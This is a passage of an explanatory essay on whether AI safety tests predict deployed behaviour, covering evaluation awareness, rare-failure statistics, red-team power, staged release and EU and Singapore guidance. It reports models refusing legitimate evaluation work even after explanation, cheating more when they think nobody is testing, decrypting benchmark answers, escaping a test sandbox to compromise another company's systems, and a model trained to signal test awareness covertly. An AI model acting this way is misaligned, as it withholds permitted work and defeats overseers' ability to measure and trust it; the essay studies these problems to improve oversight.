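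Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A grading model flagged some cases, but all the ones people read were false alarms. The researchers accept that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will catch it. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often declined to help with research they considered inappropriate.

At least the refusals don't seem to be a product of the simulation, because similar refusals occurred twice in the institute's real work. Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios. Another time, it declined to help alter transcripts so that models would take them for deployment, until a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the explanation. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are direct observations of behaviour in deployment,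 which evaluators seldom have.

### Are cues from the task harmless?

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does not necessarily invalidate a test. If the same tasks come up in deployment, the model will be suspicious there too and should behave as it did in the test. For example, a model might suspect a test whenever someone asks it to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. If it is also suspicious when a real laboratory asks, the suspicion is part of its deployed behaviour, and removing it from the test would make predictions about deployment less accurate.

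Anthropic has raised a similar possibility about Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, it suggests that considering whether a request is a test may just be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would also consider whether real attempts are tests.

The argument is sound if the model reaches the same belief in both settings, but a similar task guarantees only a similar first impression. A model that suspects a test has a reason to look for more evidence. In a real company it might find months of consistent files and messages from colleagues, while in a simulation it might find a sparse history that another model has just invented. It could therefore dismiss the suspicion in deployment and confirm it in the test. The institute's simulation is convincing on ordinary tasks, but nobody knows whether it would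 be equally convincing on the sabotage tasks, because the design includes no real examples of those tasks for comparison.

The task also has to occur in deployment, and Souly and colleagues say that models probably don't yet do most of this high-stakes work. Once companies start to assign it, later models may learn from their training data that such requests are often real. A model that behaved well only because it thought the work was a test could then behave differently on the same task. The institute's argument is strongest for short, common requests, such as a suspicious question in a chat, where the model has little evidence beyond the request itself, and weaker for long tasks that an agent can investigate as it works.

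### Does the belief change behaviour?

A simple experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and change nothing else. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this in an environment that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

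The effect is large, and the contrast between the versions suggests that evaluators can't assume an estimate for one release holds for the next. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

If the effect is real, even the 34 percent could be too low as a guide to deployment, because the model may have suspected it was being tested in some of the runs without the line. Suppose it did in a fifth of those runs, and cheated in 7 percent of that fifth. The rate in the other runs would then be (34 − 0.2 × 7) ÷ 0.8, or about 41 percent. To make this correction, an evaluator would need to know how often the model was suspicious, which is hard to find out.

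*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found a similar pattern. A note saying that the task was an evaluation made models mention testing more and greatly reduced their bias. Without the note, most models showed few clear signs of awareness that they were being tested. The paper concludes that hidden awareness is unlikely to explain the original bias, since a model that already knew about the test would have learned nothing from the note. That is reasonable if awareness is all or nothing, but the note could have turned a model's vague suspicion into certainty.

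Other researchers have altered the model's reasoning or internal activity instead of its instructions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took covert actions more often when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the situation, and less often when the researchers inserted reasoning about being evaluated. Anthropic weakened the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent a test. According to the account quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations.

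Donnelly and colleagues report that in 2026 Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. They also cite 2025 work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effects varied in size and direction between models.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports another null result, from 15 models. Models stated a commitment more often after a cue in the user's message than after one in a tool's output, and the researchers checked whether awareness of testing explained the gap. On 11 of the models, fewer than 5 percent of runs in any condition showed awareness. When the researchers removed those runs, no model's gap shrank by more than 0.002, and some gaps grew. The check covers only awareness that a judge could see in the reasoning,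 but it gives a reason not to blame every odd result on evaluation awareness.

In most of these experiments, a model that believed it was in a test behaved better, so a test would make it look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's measured ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. An ordinary research question has no answer key for the model to find, so those successes wouldn't carry over to deployment.

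Recent system cards report a good deal of test awareness but include less about its effects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models. That month it described the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant, and the awareness as "not always verbalized".

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts reached the threshold on this score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

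The 43 percent figure is not the audit's error rate. A choice might be small, and the judge inferred its connection to awareness without any experiment that removed the awareness to see what changed. As cheema complains, the system card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how far to adjust the audit's other results.

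### Making tests more realistic

A model can't behave differently in tests on purpose if it can't tell them from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists realistic test environments among the main remedies, along with limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and suppressing their awareness of being tested.

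Making tests more realistic is the response with the best evidence behind it. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be almost as realistic as real ones. The UK scaffold also improved on the original Petri, whose transcripts Sonnet 4.5 picked as the more test-like in 74 percent of comparisons between the two.

But both successes depend on having real tasks to copy, and the evidence is weakest for the dangerous situations that evaluators worry about most. The next model may also detect a simulation that today's detector misses, so evaluators have to repeat the check with every release.

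Selecting for realism can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the UK study, the evaluator model could rewind a conversation after the tested model voiced suspicion and try again, so the final branch contained fewer mentions of testing. Souly and colleagues point out that the tested model may sometimes still have been aware in that branch without the evaluator detecting it. They think this effect is small for now, because the evaluator doesn't search very hard. A developer that repeatedly revised its tests until the mentions disappeared would have more reason to worry.

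### Teaching models less about tests

Developers could also leave descriptions of evaluations out of the training data. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowledge about evaluations can make a model behave more safely even if the model never mentions evaluations. If so, removing that knowledge should bring test results closer to ordinary behaviour.

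However, models seem to learn the distinction without much help. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for it in six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one real user's message, the best probe for each model identified which was the test more than 70 percent of the time. The Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, had a weaker form of the distinction before any training as assistants.

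This isn't surprising if exam questions are recognisable from the way they are written. A developer could remove every paper about benchmarks and still leave millions of school tests in the training data. The BrowseComp cases also show that an agent with web access can find material about a test while taking it, even if that material was left out of its training data.

### Suppressing awareness

Some researchers try to weaken a model's awareness of being tested by steering it, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. Steering made Opus 4.6 mention testing less, but it had much less effect on awareness that the model didn't mention, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*. Steering also alters the model, so the evaluator is no longer testing exactly the system that people will use.

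Santos-Grueiro tried to train models not to behave differently in tests and in deployment. A probe learns to distinguish the two from the model's last layer, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. The experiments used two small open-weight models and three artificial failures: agreeing with a false claim when the prompt seemed to come from a flat-earther, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a secret in "debug mode".

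The training could suppress the failures without measurable harm to the task, but the probe was a poor guide to whether it had worked. In one run, the probe's accuracy had already fallen to chance at a training pressure of about 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther until the pressure reached about 1.0. With insecure code, the bad behaviour stopped even though the probe could still detect the year. In some runs, a failure disappeared and then came back as the pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes this kind of conditional behaviour harder to sustain but can't guarantee its absence. The three cues were also much more obvious than the differences between a good simulation and real use.

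### Measuring awareness and its effect

If evaluators can't keep a model from recognising that it is being tested, they can still measure that awareness, usually by having a judge check the model's reasoning for mentions of testing. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because it mentioned testing too often.

A low rate is much less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the model among the company's most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

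Reading a model's internal activity isn't yet a dependable alternative. Heidari and colleagues compared their probes with what the models wrote on 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than with a randomly chosen direction, so the probes don't predict which prompts will lead a model to mention testing. Pushing the internal activity towards "evaluation" did make models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

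To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has actually classified its situation as a test. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for this purpose by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to mention neither the symbol nor the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates the activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity, but none of these predicted it reliably.

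The model's use of the symbol depended more on the form of a question than on its purpose. When its instructions described it as a model that uses the symbol, it produced the symbol on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. It also produced the symbol on 14.8 percent of real users' conversations in WildChat, so it treated ordinary chats as tests more often than it did HarmBench requests. Evaluators can't assume that a model will distinguish tests from ordinary use the way they do.

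How much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested is more useful for predicting deployment than how well it can detect tests. cheema calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it believes somebody is testing it. Anthropic already encourages this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, where it advises Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that achieved this could detect every test without making the results less predictive of deployment.

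Evaluators can look for this invariance as peralice did, by running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. A large difference in behaviour is a strong reason to distrust the ordinary score, but a small one is harder to interpret because the model may have been equally suspicious both times. Telling the model that the task is real doesn't solve this, since a test designer could write that too.

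## What can tests show when no similar environment can be built?

Even if a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, an evaluator may be unable to build a test that resembles deployment. Some failures are so rare that they won't appear in any practical number of tests. Others involve abilities or permissions that no earlier deployment had, such as the power to make payments. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal these failures, however cleverly the evaluator samples them.

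Some situations are also too dangerous to reproduce, because the test itself could do the harm. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks had given good reason to expect this ability, but treats the model's choice to use it separately. Evaluators can often measure a dangerous ability in a safe setting, but it is much harder to learn there how often a model would use it.

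### The arithmetic of rare failures

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. If each conversation is an independent trial with failure probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tests is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Failure rate | Chance that a million tests contain a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
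|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

A million test conversations would therefore probably miss the failure in the example. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

The same formula shows what an evaluator can conclude from a clean record. If the failure rate is 3/*n*, *n* tests have about a 5 percent chance of producing no failures, so a clean record puts a 95 percent upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. After a million clean tests, the bound is 3 in a million, which is 30 times the rate in the example. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

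The bound also covers only the conditions the evaluator sampled. A million chats without a failure provide no bound on improper payments if nobody in them asked for a payment.

Engineers have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art. Some aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would require running a single machine for about 340,000 years without a failure.

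### What a clean red-team result can prove

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from July 2026, sets three requirements for inferring deployed behaviour from such tests. The tests must include enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Their requests must represent those in deployment. Good behaviour must also carry over to new wordings and new kinds of attack, because a model may have learned only to refuse certain phrases.

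The paper covers the first requirement in the most detail. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. The paper calculates the power of eight well-known test sets to distinguish a hypothetical model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time from one that does so 0.5 percent of the time. Their power ranges from 14.9 percent, for a set of 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent, for a set of 2,100. Reaching 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

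These figures depend on the assumed harm rates and the number of prompts, so they don't measure the relative quality of the test sets. The 250-prompt set measures needless refusals of safe requests, and the 2,100-prompt set is a multiple-choice quiz. But a developer who had halved a 1 percent harm rate would have only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the improvement with AdvBench's 520 prompts.

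It takes fewer prompts to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate than to compare two models. Testing a model on 299 prompts with no harmful response rules out a rate of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and seven of the eight sets are that large. None is large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass every prompt in AdvBench 59.4 percent of the time.

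The paper also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares a model with harm rate *p* to one with half that rate:

> likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose an evaluator initially considers the two rates equally likely. If *p* is 1 percent, a clean run on 520 prompts gives a ratio of about 0.07 and should lower the probability of the worse rate from 50 to about 7 percent. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 percent. The paper concludes that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far, but that no benchmark of feasible size can certify the absence of the rarest harms. Its example of a feasible limit is 100,000 independent prompts. That number is debatable, since OpenAI ran about 300,000 simulated conversations in one check, but tripling the number of prompts only makes the lowest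 detectable rate three times smaller.

Test prompts are also rarely independent. Designers often write many of them from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. The usual correction is:

> effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

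Companies seldom publish enough to make this correction. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, the paper found only one result with the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials, and none with a measure of dependence. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know that rate because they receive individual responses.

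### Sampling where failures are likelier

Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators could estimate rarer failures by stratified sampling, which means sorting conversations into groups, testing more from the risky groups, and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the failure rate of 1 in 10 million comes entirely from the 1 percent of conversations in which an agent deletes files, so that the agent fails in 1 in 100,000 of those. An evaluator who tests only that group needs about 300,000 tests, instead of 30 million, for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. The overall rate is then the group's failure rate multiplied by its 1 percent share, as in the transport formula.

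This works only if the evaluator knows where to look for failures. If they also occur in the other 99 percent of conversations, the estimate will be too low, and even a million tests of those conversations with no failures would be consistent with an overall rate about 30 times the one in the example. Stratified sampling lets evaluators measure known dangers with far fewer tests, but it helps less in showing that there are no others.

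Evaluators can also skew the model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74 percent produced at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

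To avoid sampling so many answers, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer a weight:

> weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled. For instance, if 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers' estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

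The altered model has to produce every important kind of failure, though. Suppose one kind of answer makes up half of the original model's harmful answers, but the altered model hardly ever gives it. Most estimates will then be about half the true rate, and the occasional sample that includes such an answer will give it a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

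Distortion is hard to avoid when a test is designed to produce rare behaviours more often. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) generated a billion short responses from a small model to collect true examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, then compared them with the output of methods for producing such behaviours more often. None of the methods was faithful while using little computation. Special prompts took little computation but gave unrepresentative examples. Training the model on true examples eventually worked better, but finding those examples requires much of the sampling that the method was meant to save. Weighting can correct some of the distortion, but not for kinds of failure that never appear in the sample.

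*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the original model and devotes more of the sampling to promising half-written answers. It describes the whole field as being at an early stage. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, whereas an agent's failure may depend on a hundred earlier actions. Their method also requires access to the model's weights.

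Evaluators can also extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. They measured how quickly the highest of these probabilities rose as they included more requests, then extended the trend. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time.

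That is useful as a warning, but the method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this because one model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same instructions, but a developer adding payments to an agent can't be sure of it.

### Several test environments instead of one

When no single environment resembles deployment, an evaluator can test the system in many that differ from one another. This applies Wylie's argument for varied sources to tests. To test a payments agent, the evaluator might vary the company, the refund policy, the payment software and the customer's patience. If the agent asks for confirmation before every large payment in these tests, the evaluator has some reason to expect it to do so for a new company too.

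Evaluators can create variations to test, whereas archaeologists must take whatever variety history has left them. But evaluators may not guess which variations matter. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The rewordings weren't meant to defeat the tested models' safeguards, but some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the worst rewording, so a test with only the original wording would have been badly misleading. The first figure is too small to check with the 10,000 ordinary samples they took.

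The argument fails if the test environments share something that deployment lacks. For example, twenty simulated companies may all have suspiciously tidy records because the same model invented them. Together they then provide little more evidence than one would, much as a custom found among twenty peoples is weaker evidence if they all inherited it from the same ancestors.

An evaluator can also combine sources that each resemble a different part of the target, as Gould did with carnivores and hunter-gatherers. Records of an older agent might show how often customers demand improper refunds, and a simulation might show how the new agent handles payments it can't reverse. Neither would show how the new agent handles those customers when the money is real, so the evaluator still has to justify combining the two sources.

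### Testing for the worst case

Evaluators sometimes make a test deliberately harsher than deployment. Suppose that, with all the outer safeguards switched off, skilled attackers can make an agent send an improper payment in 2 percent of attempts. Ordinary customers should then succeed less often. The evaluator can treat the 2 percent as an upper bound but not as a forecast, because the real rate might be 1 percent or one in a billion.

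The bound holds only if the test is harsher than deployment, which is hard to judge by intuition. In AuthorizationBench, ordinary pressure led to more overreach than planted attacks did. A bound on a single attempt can also greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

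A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the same attack would have worked on a dangerous model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with invented figures. If a team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed list might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if the test had to distinguish a rate of 1 harmful response in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. But a team that succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model learns nothing from a failure.

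To measure the team's success rate, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. This is source-side work, and according to the paper, companies almost never report the result. The control can still mislead evaluators if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability while the reference model doesn't. The paper also warns that when an expert sends a hundred messages in a campaign, each building on the last reply, evaluators should count them as one trial rather than a hundred.

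Evaluators can also avoid running a whole dangerous task by dividing it into milestones. They set up the situation an agent would face at each one and test whether it can take the next step. In a 2024 evaluation, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what forty such failures would imply about an agent that can keep trying.

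What tests can show depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports, with 97.5 percent confidence, the claim that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. Readers therefore need a description of the deployment, as well as the forty failures, to know which limit applies.

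Both figures depend on the assumptions that the agent does no better in the situations it reaches by itself than in the prepared ones, whatever happened earlier, and that it can't take another route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link from test to deployment the "transport assumption" and stress that the test doesn't check it. They cite evidence that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task, so the assumption may fail in a way that makes an agent seem safer than it is.

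### Mechanisms and narrower conclusions

Evidence about how a mechanism works can cover events that nobody could sample. For instance, if all of a company's payments must pass through software with a daily limit of $500, the limit applies to new permissions as well as old ones, and the evaluator can check it without risking any money.

This argument assumes that the software works as intended and that the agent has no other way to move money. Those assumptions can be wrong too, as OpenAI learned when its models got out of the sandbox. The argument is also much weaker if the barrier is a disposition inside the model, such as reluctance to break rules, because researchers can't yet reliably identify such dispositions from its internal activity.

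The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended a "dependability case" for important software, an explicit argument that the system is dependable, based on its properties and on stated assumptions about its environment. The case usually combines tests with other evidence, because testing alone is seldom enough. Writing the assumptions down lets an independent reviewer challenge specific ones, though they may still be false.

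Evaluators can also limit their claims to the kinds of cases they tested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an evaluation procedure raised no false alarms on 20 components. From this it gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false alarm rate for components sampled in the same way, with no guarantee for kinds of component that the test didn't include. An evaluator of the payments agent could report an upper limit for refunds under $500 in English and make no claim about larger sums or other languages.

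A conclusion this narrow is useful only if the deployment is equally narrow. Unlike an archaeologist, a developer can change the target to match the source. The company can restrict the agent to small refunds in English until somebody has tested it on other cases. But customers may find ways around the restriction, and the company will probably want to lift it soon.

### Gradual release with monitoring

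Developers can also extend a deployment in stages and check their predictions at each one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such a path, from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then to public release. At each stage, the developer can record real behaviour and use it for a check like Starna's on the gorgets, but monitoring can detect a failure only after it has happened.

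By the rule of three, 10,000 conversations without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a next stage of 100,000 conversations would produce an average of 30 failures. To keep the average at three or below, each new stage could be no larger than all the earlier failure-free stages combined. Ten such stages would take the total from 10,000 to about 10 million conversations. Gradual release therefore can't prevent the first failure, but it limits how many occur before somebody can respond.

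This calculation assumes that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches half, the bound doubles. If staff read a random 1 percent of a million conversations and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3 in 10,000, because they have checked only 10,000 conversations. They can do better by reading more of the suspicious ones. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) does this for simpler models that sort items into categories. It divides the cases into groups and, within each group, samples more of the cases where an error seems likely. The grouping provides some protection if the estimates of which cases are suspicious are unreliable.

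Early users may also not be representative of later ones. Employees who test an agent for a month are unlikely to defraud their employer, and criminals may not take an interest until the agent handles large sums. Jones and colleagues add that even when the users are the same, a small trial can miss failures that appear at full scale because there are more requests. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring after the last stage and be able to withdraw a permission quickly.

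How much harm a company can prevent after an agent acts depends on the kind of failure. If the company holds each payment for an hour, it can cancel an improper one after the agent sends it. But it can't recall private data once the agent has published it, so it has to limit the agent's access to that data before releasing the agent.

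## What do rules and official guidance require of test environments?

The company that decides how quickly to release an agent usually also decides how closely its tests should resemble deployment. Public authorities have begun to limit that freedom. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, and a voluntary code that explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply with it. Singapore, South Korea and the United States have published non-binding advice.

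### The EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed requirements. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide such models. These companies must always assess four risks: loss of human control, serious cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

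The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, though the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Developers who don't sign, such as Meta, which announced its refusal in July 2025, must show compliance in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

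Samwald and colleagues require tests to have external validity, so that the results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is. Variety is useful here for the same reason as in Wylie's account of sources. A list of differences is weaker evidence than variety, because a developer could record that the tested model had no memory of earlier conversations without knowing whether memory would change the result.

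The Code also requires developers to "match the expected use context", for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools. They infer this context from their own planned products and from known products that use similar models. They must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and reduce the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming. A single test may not meet all these requirements, because an attacker's scaffold can differ a good deal from a customer's. The Code's examples don't include users, memory or length of interaction, though "use context" could reasonably cover them.

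These requirements apply to the full assessment before release, but not to lighter tests during development. After release, developers must monitor the model. They must also update their report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, if the model's tools or uses change enough to undermine the case for its safety, or if new developments undermine the external validity of earlier tests.

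The Code doesn't expressly require developers to compare forecasts with outcomes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The nearest provision requires safety margins to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can know that accuracy only if it kept its earlier forecasts and recorded the outcomes.

### When one model can stand in for another

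The Code also has a rule for analogies between models. A developer can skip some of the checks on a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. The reference model is the source of the analogy and the new model is the target, and the developer infers that the new model's risk is acceptable too.

The developer begins by choosing a reference model that meets three conditions:

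1. The model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office.
2. The developer has enough information about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Developers automatically meet this condition for their own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

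The developer then compares the new model with the reference model, and must establish that:

1. It can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, that would lead anyone to expect a material increase in risk.

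A model that passes needs no independent evaluation for that risk, and its developer need not give outside researchers free access to monitor it. The developer must still run its own tests on the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The condition about known differences is close to Wylie's account of relevance, because a difference counts only if it could affect the risk. This is more sensible than requiring general similarity between test and deployment. But the condition covers only differences the developer knows about, so it is open to Trott's objection to simple induction.

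The benchmark condition is more relevant to some risks than to others. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model and releases a smaller version with the same tools, and the smaller version does worse on every hacking test. Those results are good evidence that the smaller version adds little risk of serious cyberattacks, because an attacker would rely on its hacking ability. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, which also depends on how the model tends to use its abilities.

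Models with similar scores can also respond differently to a scaffold. In a small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude and GPT-4o scored similarly until added instructions raised only Claude's score.

Small differences might also accumulate. The conditions for a reference model don't include outside evaluation, so a developer could apparently use a model that passed by comparison as the reference for the next one. Ten successive increases of 1 percent compound to about 10.5 percent. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the comparison, but it doesn't specify how wide.

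The public will find these comparisons hard to check. CSET criticises the Code for requiring developers to publish so little. A developer does not have to publish even a summary of its report on a model that counts as similarly safe.

### Data and real-world tests under the AI Act

The AI Act's articles on test conditions mainly concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. A company that sells a hiring tool in Portugal would therefore have trouble defending a test that used only American CVs.

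Article 60 also allows providers to test many of these systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Providers need a plan approved by the national authority and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

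A test of this kind resembles deployment more closely than a simulation does, but its safeguards introduce differences. People who have consented know they are in a test, and a system may also act differently when somebody can undo its decisions, as the models in Pochampally's scenarios did. Because the law allows the most realistic tests only where mistakes are reversible, providers have to study irreversible actions another way.

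Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

An airline's refund agent probably wouldn't count as a high-risk system or a systemic risk, so its builders would have to rely on voluntary advice.

### Advice from Singapore and the United States

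The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers this kind of product. It recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, with the same filters and safeguards. The test environment should reproduce any memory, including earlier conversations that might affect behaviour, and faithfully copy the system's connections to its tools and what those tools return. The environment should also be isolated enough not to affect live systems, but isolation can make a test less realistic. For example, an isolated copy of the airline's database won't change while the agent is working unless the evaluator simulates other people's bookings.

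The advice also covers how people use the system. Tests should include vague and explicit requests, harmless and malicious ones, and different kinds of user. For a system that writes medical notes, the institute suggests testing it on summarising consultations instead of on multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should examine the steps an agent took as well as the result, and keep monitoring after release because tools and habits change.

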